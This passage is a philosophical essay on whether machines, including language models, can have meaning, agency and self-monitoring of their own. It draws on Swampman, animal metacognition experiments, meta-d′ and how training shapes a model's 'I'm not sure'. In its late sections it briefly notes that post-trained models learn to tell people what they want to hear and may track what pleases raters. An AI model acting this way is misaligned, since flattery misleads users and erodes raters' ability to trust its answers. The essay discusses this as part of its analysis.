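Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts, at least at first. Swampman can't *recognise* a friend, because he has never met her, and he can't mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he didn't learn the word from encountering houses. Many philosophers have found this incredible and treat Swampman as a refutation of theories like Millikan's. She accepts the result, and holds that neither Swampman's heart nor his brain states have a proper function. Her theory is meant to explain what functions are in the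 actual world, much as chemistry explains what water is, and she doesn't think intuitions about a freak accident count for much against it.

If Swampman went on a quiz show, he would pass on exactly the questions Davidson would have passed on. Damage to his memory would make him pass more often. So he monitors and controls his own thinking in the functional sense, and his reports depend on his own states, although on Millikan's theory his "I'm not sure" isn't about anything.

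If that is too much to believe, then Swampman's present state must be enough for his doubts to be about something. But the same standard would have to apply to machines, and the fact that engineers designed them would no longer count against them. Whether any existing machine is enough like Swampman in the respects that matter would remain an open question, and the answer would depend on how the machine works.

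Millikan's theory helps with the copy of B's finished formula, a difficult case for Dretske. The copy exists because the original formula worked, and for Millikan that kind of copying is how functions pass from one generation to the next. Only a formula that someone typed accidentally by falling asleep on the keyboard would be in Swampman's position.

### Original and derived agency

A sceptic could concede all this about meaning and still hold that a machine's decisions are really its designer's. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of philosophy notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, states this claim in terms parallel to those for meaning. It says that an agent must have *original* agency, which it doesn't get from anyone else, and that anything somebody designs and programs has only *derived* agency. That includes every machine, so the argument concludes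 that no machine can be an agent.

The notes begin with an android imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf. It looks and acts like a human being, but its programmer controls everything it thinks and chooses, from moment to moment. Wolf concludes that it would be irrational to resent the android or feel grateful to it, because it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of the programmer. The notes reply that Wolf's programmer is an *operator*, and that the android is like an underwater vehicle that someone steers from a ship. Resentment makes sense, they say, because anger at the android is anger at the operator. If the android says, "I may have misread that", any doubt is also the operator's. The operator notices the android's mistakes and decides what to do, so all the monitoring happens in the operator's head.

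A programmed machine runs without such help. The notes describe Ted, a paranoid survivalist, who first rigs up a gun with strings so that it fires when anyone opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that compares faces with a stored list of friends, and adds someone's face whenever Ted opens the door and talks normally to them. The robot has learned to spare the postman, but when the postman falls ill, it kills his substitute. According to the notes, Ted belongs in a secure hospital and the robot belongs on the scrap heap, just like the strings. They add that learning makes no difference, because the agency of a machine that learns by reward and punishment comes from whoever hands these out. If the machine surprises its designer, the designer only earns more praise.

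This is convincing about blame, but being to blame for a judgment isn't the same as making it. Ted never judged that the substitute postman was an enemy. If he had looked out of the window, he might have noticed the uniform and put down his gun. He is to blame because he built and armed a machine that would reach verdicts like this one, including some he would have rejected. The point about rewards also proves too much, since it would apply equally to children, whom parents and teachers reward and punish for years.

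### What the programmer doesn't supply

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) takes up the claim about derived agency through an argument that Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. Baker held that acting requires forming intentions, and that to form an intention is to think, with approval, "I shall do this". That takes a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself *as* oneself. She argued that machines have only third-person information, and that no amount of it could produce such a perspective. She concluded, among other things, that computers can't even try to avoid mistakes, since trying is intentional. If she is right, this applies to version B too, even though it reduces its mistakes.

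Berkich thinks this is too strict a requirement for an intention. He prefers an account of Davidson's, on which someone acts intentionally if her beliefs and attitudes cause the action in the right way. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger intentionally climbs the nearest tree. If he first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the tiger would probably catch him. Baker herself later allowed that a dog has a rudimentary first-person perspective, because it digs for a bone from its own position in the world without any concept of itself. Metacognition may not require a self-concept either. Nelson and Narens require a meta level with a model of the object level, but the model doesn't have to be labelled "me".

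His other reply is that Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a toy car that can only follow the route set by the notches a programmer has cut in a plastic disc. But one could add an echo sounder, and a disc that cuts new notches in itself when the car meets an obstacle. The car might also adjust the notches according to whether it was getting closer to a goal, or discard the discs that got it stuck and make variations on the rest. The Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* did something comparable when they mapped the terrain and worked out their own routes to the destinations mission control had given them.

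That refutes the idea that a machine has only the information its programmer gave it. It doesn't follow that the machine is an agent, because a thermometer also has information that its maker didn't supply, and so did Ted's robot. Berkich calls the rovers' intentions the crudest sort and leaves open whether any computation could amount to having beliefs. His argument removes one reason to think machine agency is impossible.

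*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) offers a positive test. It allows a machine to be an agent even if its algorithms fully explain and predict what it does, provided we can *also* explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives. That seems a better test than unpredictability, but it needs a qualification when the behaviour is an expression of doubt. Suppose version B passes on a river question because of its bad record, then prints a stock sentence about rivers being a difficult subject. The sentence gives a reason that fits the behaviour but isn't why B passed.

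### A machine that writes its own rules

In 2022 the computer scientist Richard Evans proposed that a machine could have original intentionality if it reprogrammed itself. He took the idea from Immanuel Kant, who held that a thinker is bound only by rules it gives itself. In the vending machine, state Q counts as "a quarter is here" because the owners count it that way. For the meaning to be original, the machine itself would have to count Q that way. Evans explains this as constructing rules and then applying them, so the machine must write the rules that determine what its inputs count as.

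In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) describes a working program that he based on Kant's theory of the mind. It receives a series of unlabelled sensor readings and has to explain them as the behaviour of lasting objects that change according to general laws. If a light sensor read dark, bright, dark, bright, for example, a suitable theory would be that whatever is dark becomes bright at the next step, and vice versa. The program can construct any rules, provided the finished theory satisfies certain conditions of unity, one of which is that every change must have a causal rule behind it. The rules are explicit, so people can read and check them. Evans reports that the theory the program learned from a record of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, is provably correct.

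Evans wrote the conditions of unity, as a sceptic will point out, but they determine what kind of theory is acceptable and leave the program to find one. If Kant was right that every mind needs such conditions, they are no more an outside imposition on the program than on us. A more serious worry is that a machine that made its own rules could never be wrong. If it decides both what counts as a quarter and whether this coin is one, whatever it accepts will be a quarter by its own standard. Evans turns from Kant to Hegel to try to deal with this, and proposes requiring the machine to defer to the external world. Searle would object to self-written rules for the same reason as to learned ones.

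The program writes its own rules but has rather little metacognition. Evans says that he has not implemented any aspect of self-consciousness. The program builds theories about its sensors but has no representation of itself doing so. He plans to make some of its activity perceptible to it, which would force it to construct a theory of its own mental processes, though he notes that this theory might be inaccurate. Meta-AQUA could diagnose its own reasoning, but only with categories that Cox had written, whereas the program Evans plans would have to find its own categories.

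### Dictating a verdict and building a judge

A legislature could try to fix the outcome of every possible case in advance, so that courts only had to look up the answer. Or it could appoint judges, tell them what the law is meant to achieve, and let them develop their own precedents. The legislature would still be responsible for having set up the courts, and it might regret some of the appointments, but the judgments would be the judges' own.

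Designers have a similar choice. Wolf's operator dictates each verdict as it comes up. Version A's programmer settled the rule in advance, while version B's left the program to learn when to trust itself. One test of how far a designer has gone towards building a judge is what would happen if she and the machine disagreed about a case. She is dictating if the machine's verdict counts as a malfunction simply because it isn't hers. She has built something that judges if the disagreement is about which of them has the evidence right, and the machine's later results could show that she was mistaken.

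Dennett's robot would pass this test easily. Suppose its owner drew it a map of water sources before going to sleep, and was sure that the map was good. By 2300 the robot has followed it to eleven dry riverbeds and stopped relying on it. The map's accuracy matters because a bad enough mistake would kill the owner, but he has been unconscious for centuries and has never doubted the map. If he woke up in 2401 and insisted that it was right, he would be disagreeing with the robot, and the dry riverbeds would be evidence that the robot was correct.

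## 2001 to 2020: how psychologists test for self-monitoring, and where people learn it

Dennett's robot came to distrust a map, which is outside it. Distrusting one's own memory is different, and it is hard to demonstrate in a creature that can't talk. Psychologists have tried to test for it in animals by letting them decline a question, much as the quiz program can pass.

### Animals that decline a test

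Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two monkeys on a touchscreen. A monkey saw a picture, and after a delay it usually had a choice between two symbols. One symbol led to a memory test, in which the monkey had to pick out the picture from four. A right answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. The other symbol let the monkey skip the test and get a food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts. On some trials only the first symbol appeared, so the monkey had to take the test.

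If a monkey declines when it has forgotten, it should do better on the tests it chooses than on the compulsory ones, and both monkeys did. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, longer delays made the monkeys less accurate in general and more likely to decline, but they stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take. Hampton also left out the picture on occasional trials, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined more often on those trials.

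The monkeys had to choose before they saw the test, so they can't have been reacting to pictures that looked difficult. They also did better on chosen tests when the delay was always the same, which rules out the possibility that they had only learned to decline after a long wait, a rule that requires no access to memory. Something that varied from trial to trial must have guided them, most obviously the strength of the memory. But a monkey might also have noticed that it was scratching itself when the picture appeared, and that would be information about its behaviour rather than its memory.

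*The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2004) brought together experiments on monkeys, people and a dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was at 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let it skip to an easier trial. It skipped mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it also made most of its mistakes. Monkeys did something similar when judging whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots. *Monkeys Show They Know What They Know* (Wright, 2004) describes a memory version, in which two monkeys saw a series of pictures and then a single one, and could respond "there", "not there" or "don't know".

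People produce very similar results on these tasks. *Uncertainty monitoring and metacognition by animals* (2005) calls this one of the strongest known similarities between human and animal performance. When experimenters ask people why they skipped a trial, they usually say that they felt uncertain. The dolphin may skip trials for the same reason, or it may have learned that tones just below 2,100 hertz seldom bring a reward and that the third paddle is the best response to them. In the second case, it would be sorting tones into three groups without having to monitor anything about itself.

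The journal published 21 commentaries alongside the article, and their opinions varied widely, according to Science News' *Unsure Minds*. Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, objected that the research did not sufficiently separate monitoring from control. For example, two students might each leave ten exam questions blank, one because she doubts her answers and the other because he is afraid of losing marks. The number of blanks wouldn't show which student is better at judging what they know.

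Later experiments dealt with some of these worries. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys answer first and then bet on the answer. A high bet won a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a low bet always won a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, addressed the criticism that animals learn which trials to avoid through long training on one kind of test. Their six monkeys kept declining trials appropriately when the tests changed, which is hard to explain if they had only learned to avoid particular stimuli.

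### A belief about the box or about oneself?

In 2008, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that all these results have a *first-order explanation*, in which the animal doesn't represent its own states. He assumed only that beliefs and desires come in different strengths. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a monkey, a wrong one −1 (because it brings a tedious pause), and skipping 0.2. If the monkey believes to degree 0.9 that the box is dense, answering "dense" is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it answers. If it believes this only to degree 0.5, answering is worth 0, which is less than skipping, so it skips. To choose this way, the monkey needs a belief about the box and some desires about food, but no belief about its own belief.

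The same approach works for Hampton's monkeys. A monkey can try to recall what was on the screen, which involves thinking about the screen rather than its own memory. If it recalls nothing, it has only weak beliefs about which picture to touch.

Carruthers's argument also applies to the quiz program. Its confidence of 0.8 could mean "I'm probably right that the lake is Titicaca" or just "the lake is probably Titicaca". When the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence, the program would pass and answer on the same questions under either reading, so its behaviour can't show which is correct.

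To explain why an animal sometimes stops to gather more information, Carruthers added a gatekeeping mechanism. When two competing plans are too close in strength, it keeps the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one. Critics replied that a mechanism that assesses the outputs of first-order thinking and intervenes when they conflict is itself metacognition. They seem to be right by Nelson and Narens's definition, since the mechanism both monitors and controls, but Carruthers required more for metacognition. The dispute is partly about what should count as metacognition and partly about mechanisms, which brain experiments can help clarify.

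Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. They made the task harder by making the proportions more equal, and recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Before the rat learned the outcome, the activity of many of these neurons differed between correct and incorrect choices, even when the mixture was the same.

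When the mixture was easier, the signal indicated more confidence in right choices but less in wrong ones. A rat would get an easy mixture wrong only if random variation in its sense of smell pushed its impression across the boundary between the odours, and the impression would usually end up only just on the wrong side. The rat would then have weak evidence for its choice, even though the mixture was easy. So the neurons can't have been responding only to the mixture. The rats also had to wait a few seconds for their reward, and they were more likely to give up and start again when they had good reason to doubt their choice.

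This is strong evidence against the idea that the animals just learn which stimuli are unprofitable. It is weaker evidence against Carruthers, because a weak belief about an odour is also an internal state and would vary in the same way. Other experiments test his view more closely. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, note that temporarily shutting down prefrontal areas in rodents and monkeys can change how well their confidence tracks their accuracy without changing the accuracy. If confidence were just the strength of the belief that drives the choice, we would expect the choices to become less accurate too. Carruthers could reply that the treatment disturbs how animals weigh beliefs against rewards. Heyes and colleagues cautiously conclude that a separate computation may be involved, though possibly an automatic one that the animals learned through reward.

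### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Experiments like these need a way to measure how well a subject monitors itself, separately from how well it remembers or sees. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called *meta-d′*, and two years later Lau and Stephen Fleming wrote a guide to such measures.

The idea builds on an older measure, *d′*. In a test where someone has to say whether each picture is old or new, old pictures feel more familiar on average, but familiarity varies within both kinds. *d′* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. If *d′* is 2, the midpoint between the averages is one standard deviation from each, and a person who says "old" whenever familiarity is above that midpoint will be right about 84 per cent of the time.

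Ana and Ben each judge whether 1,000 pictures are old or new, and say whether they are sure. Half the pictures are old, and both people have a d′ of 2. Ana monitors her memory ideally, and says "sure" when a picture's familiarity is at least one standard deviation from the midpoint. The average familiarity of old pictures is one standard deviation above the midpoint, so she is both right and sure about half of them. The rest of her results for old pictures follow from the shape of the bell curve, and the proportions are the same for new pictures by symmetry.

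| | Right and sure | Right and unsure | Wrong and unsure | Wrong and sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 341 | 136 | 23 |
| Ben | 472 | 369 | 108 | 51 |

Ana and Ben are each right 841 times and say "sure" 523 times, so they are equally accurate and equally confident overall. But Ana's confidence is a better guide to whether she is right, because she is sure of 59 per cent of her right answers and 14 per cent of her wrong ones, while Ben is sure of 56 per cent of his right answers and 32 per cent of his wrong ones.

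*Contested science* defines meta-d′ as the d′ that would be expected to produce a person's confidence ratings if their monitoring were ideal. Ana's monitoring is ideal, so her meta-d′ is 2. Ben's is about 1, because an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 and a suitable cut-off for "sure" would, like Ben, be sure of about 56 per cent of right answers and 32 per cent of wrong ones. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, as if Ben rated his confidence using a noisier version of the evidence he used to answer.

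A simpler measure is the gap between the two percentages, which is 45 points for Ana and 24 for Ben. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses a measure of this kind, the difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers, but notes that such measures may be more biased than those based on d′. For example, a third person with a poor memory, whose actual d′ was 1, would have the same gap as Ben even if she monitored her memory perfectly. The ratio would distinguish her from Ben, since hers would be 1.

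The ratio can exceed 1. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* gives the example of someone who has to answer in a hurry and realises the mistake a moment later.

A good score doesn't show where the confidence came from, though. Some pictures are hard for nearly everybody, so Ben could improve his meta-d′ by memorising a list of them and saying "unsure" whenever one came up, without consulting his memory of the pictures. Meta-d′ measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the ratings depend on the state they describe.

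### Monitoring without thoughts about thoughts

Carruthers reserved "metacognition" for cases that involve *metarepresentation*, a representation of another representation, such as the belief that one believes it will rain. The French philosopher Joëlle Proust, one of the commentators on Smith's article, has argued since 2003 that this definition ties together two different abilities.

People can metarepresent a thought without evaluating it. I can say that Ben believes Lima is in Peru, or report the same belief of my own, without any sense of how reliable the belief is. People can also evaluate their thinking without metarepresenting it. Someone who wonders whether she knows the French word for "owl" normally finds out by starting to look for it. If something begins to come quickly and easily, she feels that she knows the word. That feeling is useful because similar feelings have usually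 led to success before. It can guide her even if she lacks the concepts of memory and belief.

For Proust, a thinker can evaluate only its own thinking this way, because it has to begin the task to get the signal. If Ana wants to know whether Ben can recall the word, she learns little from the ease of her own search and has to rely on what she knows about him. So a feeling of ease may be more closely tied to the thinker's own activity than an explicit belief about that activity is. That seems right, and it strengthens the case for metacognition in simple systems like the quiz program, whose confidence comes from features of a search it has just run.

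In 2014, Shea, Boldt and colleagues, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, defined metacognition narrowly enough that not every feedback loop counts. Suppose the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line. If the neurons' firing rates differ widely, the estimate is probably unreliable, so the spread carries information about the brain's own process. That information may have no effect, so its presence alone isn't metacognition. But if the brain uses the spread to decide how much weight to give to sight, Shea and colleagues count the spread as a representation of reliability and its use as metacognition. They don't count control that responds only to the value of an outcome.

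On this account, metacognition comes in two forms. The implicit form is automatic and works inside one individual. It is widespread among animals, including people. Skilled typists, for example, slow down slightly after a mistake, even when they don't know they have made one. The explicit form uses working memory, takes effort, and lets people say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". Shea and colleagues think it is probably unique to humans.

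They also ask what the explicit form is for, given that the implicit one already works so well. They answer that my brain has access to signals about how reliable my eyesight is, but not about how reliable yours is. If we are both looking at something in the distance, we need to tell each other how clearly we saw it, so that we can give more weight to whoever saw it better. Experiments support this to some extent, since pairs of people make better visual judgements when they tell each other how confident they are. As they acknowledge, it is much more speculative to say that explicit metacognition *evolved* for this purpose.

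Shea and colleagues suggest testing animals by training them to bet high when they are confident, then reversing the rewards so that a high bet is rewarded only after a decision that is probably wrong. An animal that can use its confidence as information should be able to learn the new rule, while one in which high confidence automatically triggers a high bet should struggle.

### People who invent their reasons

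Human reports do not always meet the standard that sceptics set for machines. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people explained their own behaviour wrongly. In one, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about things like the knit or the weave. When the experimenters asked whether position might have influenced them, almost all denied it.

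Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation apply a general theory about why anyone would prefer one pair of stockings to another, rather than looking inward and misreading what they find. Quality is a much more plausible reason than being on the right. They pointed out that outsiders who only hear about such an experiment tend to guess the same reasons that the participants give, so a participant's explanation may contain nothing that an outsider couldn't have supplied.

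This evidence is about the *causes* of behaviour. A shopper who is wrong about why she liked a pair of stockings may still know which pair she liked. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are currently attending to or feeling. Confidence in a particular answer can also track whether it is correct, or meta-d′ would always be near zero. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, says that people have very limited access to the processes behind their actions, but that discussing what they perceive with others can help them detect faint signals more accurately, even when nobody tells them the right answer.

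The shoppers were certainly thinking, even though they took their explanations from a stock of ideas they shared with everyone else. If a machine does the same, that is a reason to distrust its explanations, but it doesn't by itself show that the machine has no self-monitoring, because the same reasoning would imply that the shoppers have none either.

### Learning to be unsure

Heyes and colleagues argue that people acquire explicit metacognition itself, not just their explanations, largely through *cultural learning*, in which what one person learns resembles, and depends on, what another already knows. They divide what people learn into three skills.

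**Discrimination** is telling feelings of confidence and doubt apart from other feelings. Fear of a bear is different from doubt about whether one has seen a bear, but people do confuse such feelings. In one experiment, briefly flashing a disgusted face slightly changed people's confidence in an unrelated visual task. Coaches help athletes with discrimination when they tell them that they feel "keyed up" rather than unprepared before a race.

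**Interpretation** is working out what a feeling indicates. People usually take ease as a good sign. In a study of eyewitness memory, participants saw some faces in brighter light than others during the test. The brighter light made participants less accurate but more confident. Experience can reverse this interpretation. After reading a series of statements in which the true ones were hard to read and the false ones were easy, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers give children a similar lesson when they warn that a question with an obvious answer may be a trap.

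**Broadcasting** is expressing confidence in a way that others can use. If "sure" means an 85 per cent chance to one person and 75 per cent to another, they will combine their opinions badly. Pairs of people who make decisions together soon develop a common scale, and the better they coordinate their use of it, the more accurate they become.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Schoolchildren whose teachers train them to question themselves and interpret difficulty learn more from texts and in mathematics. In one experiment, feedback on people's confidence in a visual task also improved their calibration in a memory task, so they learned more than how to respond to one kind of picture. These results show that teaching can improve metacognition, but not that people would lack it without teaching. In 2020 Heyes and colleagues knew of no research on whether cultures differ in how well people's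 confidence tracks their accuracy, as opposed to how much confidence they express. *A Special Issue Introduction* has since described a study that found differences in monitoring accuracy between people from different cultures. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* proposes that explicit metacognition spread through a combination of genes and cultural learning, which seems at least as plausible as a mainly cultural origin. Heyes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a process like natural selection has refined these skills as they passed from person to person, but they admit there is less evidence for it.

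If they are even partly right, people also learned much of their explicit self-monitoring from other people. But a girl who learned from her mother to ask herself "Am I sure?" doesn't take on her mother's doubts by learning it, and the same is true of a language model that learned to write "I'm not sure" from human text.

The comparison is limited, however, because the girl had something to apply the question to before anyone taught it to her. Heyes and colleagues cite studies suggesting that infants may inherit a basic capacity for implicit metacognition, on which explicit metacognition can later build. Suppose a teacher tells a class to reread any question that seems suspiciously easy. The rule comes from the teacher, but pupils will reread different questions because they find different ones easy. If she had instead handed out a list of the trick questions, every pupil would reread the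 same ones, even a pupil who had found them all hard.

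## Since 2022: whether training gives a network's states a meaning of their own

A language model, like version C of the quiz program, sometimes writes "I'm not sure" although nobody gave it a rule for when to be unsure. OpenAI made such models familiar when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Whether a model's doubts could be more than its designers' doubts depends on how training produces those doubts and on who the designers are.

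### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, breaks "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and recalculates these lists through many layers. In each layer, a token's list can draw on those of the tokens before it. The model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. The lists are activations, and they last only as long as the computation. The *weights*, which determine how the numbers in one layer affect those in the next, store what the model has learned.

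To train the weights, engineers feed the model the beginning of a passage and compare its prediction with the token that follows. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", training adjusts the weights so that "way" becomes more probable. The training procedure, *gradient descent*, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. Millière and Buckner report that the largest version of Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens.

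The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions. To correct this in post-training, people write examples of good replies, which the model learns to predict as it did other text. They also rate the model's own replies. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the model produces several replies to the same prompt and people rank them by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these rankings to predict how people would rank any reply. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer directly and supply the reward instead.

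### Who the designers are

Engineers choose the network's structure, the training text, the measure of error and the kinds of reply that post-training rewards, but nobody writes a routine for self-monitoring. Engineers can examine every weight without finding the part that makes the model hedge, if there is such a part.

The people who wrote the training text contribute the words for doubt and a vast number of examples of when people use them. But if someone wrote on a travel forum that she wasn't sure whether ferries cross Lake Titicaca in winter, she was describing her own ignorance and had no view about what a network would one day get wrong.

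The raters contribute a standard for hedging, since they can reward a hedge in one reply and mark it down in another. But they read only some of the replies that shape the model. The reward model scores the rest, and engineers sometimes replace human raters with another AI system. Some of the judgements behind the training therefore come from a network, and one can also ask whose judgements those are.

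All these people helped to cause whatever self-monitoring the model has, but none of them judged that the model was likely to be wrong about a particular lake. A sceptic can still say that they supply all its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière returned to their argument in a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, and a reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, made this objection. He wrote that meaning enters the system from outside, through the people who produce the text, set the training targets and interpret the output. Answering him would require showing that training can give a state a meaning, as natural selection does in Millikan's theory and learning does in Dretske's.

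### Training as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein think training can give a network's states a meaning of their own. An arrangement of weights that reduces error during training tends to persist, as a useful trait does in natural selection, so its function is whatever it did to reduce the error.

They consider the objection that mutations are random, whereas training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They reply that this makes no difference to theories like Millikan's, since both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Their reply seems right. The direction of training would count against it if that direction came from somebody's idea of what the finished state should do, as when a programmer writes a confidence rule, but gradient descent gets its direction from the errors.

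Another reader of the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, compared language models with PID controllers, the devices that hold an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune both for success, and people judge what success is. But an engineer who tunes an oven usually knows what each setting is for, so that setting's function can come from her intentions. Nobody intended a purpose for a particular pattern of activations in a language model.

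A stronger reason for caution is that selection also produces by-products, such as the thump of a heart. Researchers might be able to read a model's uncertainty from a pattern in its activations even if the pattern does nothing for the model and training never favoured it.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that shows how to check for this. The researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then used *probes*, small programs trained to read facts from activations. The probes identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the activations to indicate a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. So training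 only to predict the next move had produced states that tracked the board and guided the predictions.

Text prediction could select for a state that tracks uncertainty in much the same way. Training usually measures the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the model can narrow the name of a lake to four candidates, and over many such passages each candidate turns out to be right equally often. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, its error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, every time. If it gives one candidate 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its error is 0.03 when the favourite is right and 4.61 when it isn't, which averages about 3.46. Training therefore favours any state that spreads the probability out when a confident prediction would often fail. Goldstein and Levinstein's reasoning implies that spreading the probability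 out is that state's function, although nobody assigned it.

The people who wrote the training text don't give the state its meaning either. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines a model that learns to predict a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression means anything, and argues that text prediction doesn't need any connection between words and the world. But even this model would predict better if it spread out its probabilities when the next expression was uncertain. A state that helped it do this would have the same function as before, but it couldn't get its meaning from the text, because the text has none. If the state has any content, that content seems to be original.

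It is less clear that the content is about the model. Hundreds of names could follow "The ship's cat was called", and no amount of knowledge would settle which, whereas a better-informed model would get the name of a lake right. The formula does not distinguish these cases, so the state might mean only "many words could follow here". Carruthers gave the same kind of first-order explanation for monkeys.

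The history of training is slight evidence that the state is about the model, because what the model can predict keeps changing. A passage about lakes may be hard for it to predict early on and easy later. A state that registered only "obscure lake" would then be out of date until further training corrected it, whereas one that registered a failed search would adjust by itself. But training keeps making corrections, so either kind of state could persist. We would have to examine how the state works to find out which kind a model has.

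The words "I'm not sure" have a different history in text prediction, which trains the model to predict them where the author of a passage wrote them. An encyclopedia gives the lake's name without hesitation, so training pushes the model towards guessing a name, however uncertain the guess. On the travel forum, training pushes it towards a hedge, even if its weights already store the answer. This selects for a state that tracks writers' doubts, so even if the state has original content, that content is about other people. The state that spreads out the probabilities could exist alongside it without affecting when the model says it is unsure.

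### A function directed at the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more doubtful that predicting text gives states a meaning. They start from a problem posed by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The dictionary defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words, and nothing connects the words to the world. The same problem arises for a network that handles vectors.

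Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. They think a language model can meet the information requirement through its text, because what people write about the world depends on how the world is. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because of what others have told them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish *how* a state gets its meaning from *whether* it has one apart from anyone's interpretation. A model's states may have come to be about uranium through what people wrote, and still have that meaning without anyone interpreting them.

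The requirement about functions is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and it can succeed or fail at that without any reference to the world. Post-training may add a function whose success depends on the facts. If raters reward true answers, the model acquires the further function of producing true statements, and it fails at that function when it gives the wrong height for a mountain.

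A state that tracks the model's own predictions is an easier case than one about uranium. It is directly connected to what it tracks, so it doesn't need testimony. Text prediction also supplies a standard of success, because the training text shows whether each prediction was right. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allowed that text prediction alone might be enough to give states a meaning of their own in formal domains such as board games, and a model's record of predicting tokens seems at least as good a candidate. But a doubt about whether the lake really is Titicaca needs a standard for being right about lakes. Text prediction doesn't supply one, because a model predicts text better by repeating a common mistake than by correcting it.

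Whether post-training selects for doubts of this kind depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Guessing then scores better on average than declining whenever the guess has some chance of being right, so training encourages the model to guess every time. The model might have a state that tracked its chance of success, but this scoring would not connect that state with declining. Now suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point. Declining then scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is below one half. Training would strengthen a state that separated the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, *because* it separated them. That meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement, and comes close to what Dretske asked for. The engineers would have set the penalty, but the model's own mistakes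 would have determined which questions it learned to decline.

Training on examples can go either way. An engineer might write "I don't know" wherever she finds a question obscure, and the model would then imitate her doubts, like the quiz program that learned its programmer's hunches. Or she might first put many questions to the model and write "I don't know" only where it keeps failing. The two sets of examples could look much the same to a reader, but only the latter follows the model's own record. (The model might still learn just to decline certain topics.)

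All of this assumes that whoever scores the answers can recognise a right one. Goldstein and Levinstein say that after learning to predict text, models learn "to tell people what they want to hear". If raters can't check an answer and prefer a modest tone, training may favour a state that tracks when modesty pleases them. That state's content would be original in the sense that nobody stipulated it, but it would be about the raters.

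Grindrod finds it odd that post-training should determine whether a network's states have meaning, arguing that it is a relatively marginal procedure and that GPT-3 wrote impressive text without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that post-training has since become more and more central to what models can do. In any case, theories like theirs don't base meaning on impressive performance. A small amount of training can change what counts as an error, which is important for a state that tracks the chance of error.

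Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how a representation connects with things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière now raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, because its training history is so unlike ours. A state that treats the cat's name and the lake's name alike might be an example, in which case "I don't know" would be only a rough translation of it.

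### Meaning through a shared language

Grindrod starts instead with the words a model produces. People can use words meaningfully because a language already exists, and perhaps models can do so for the same reason.

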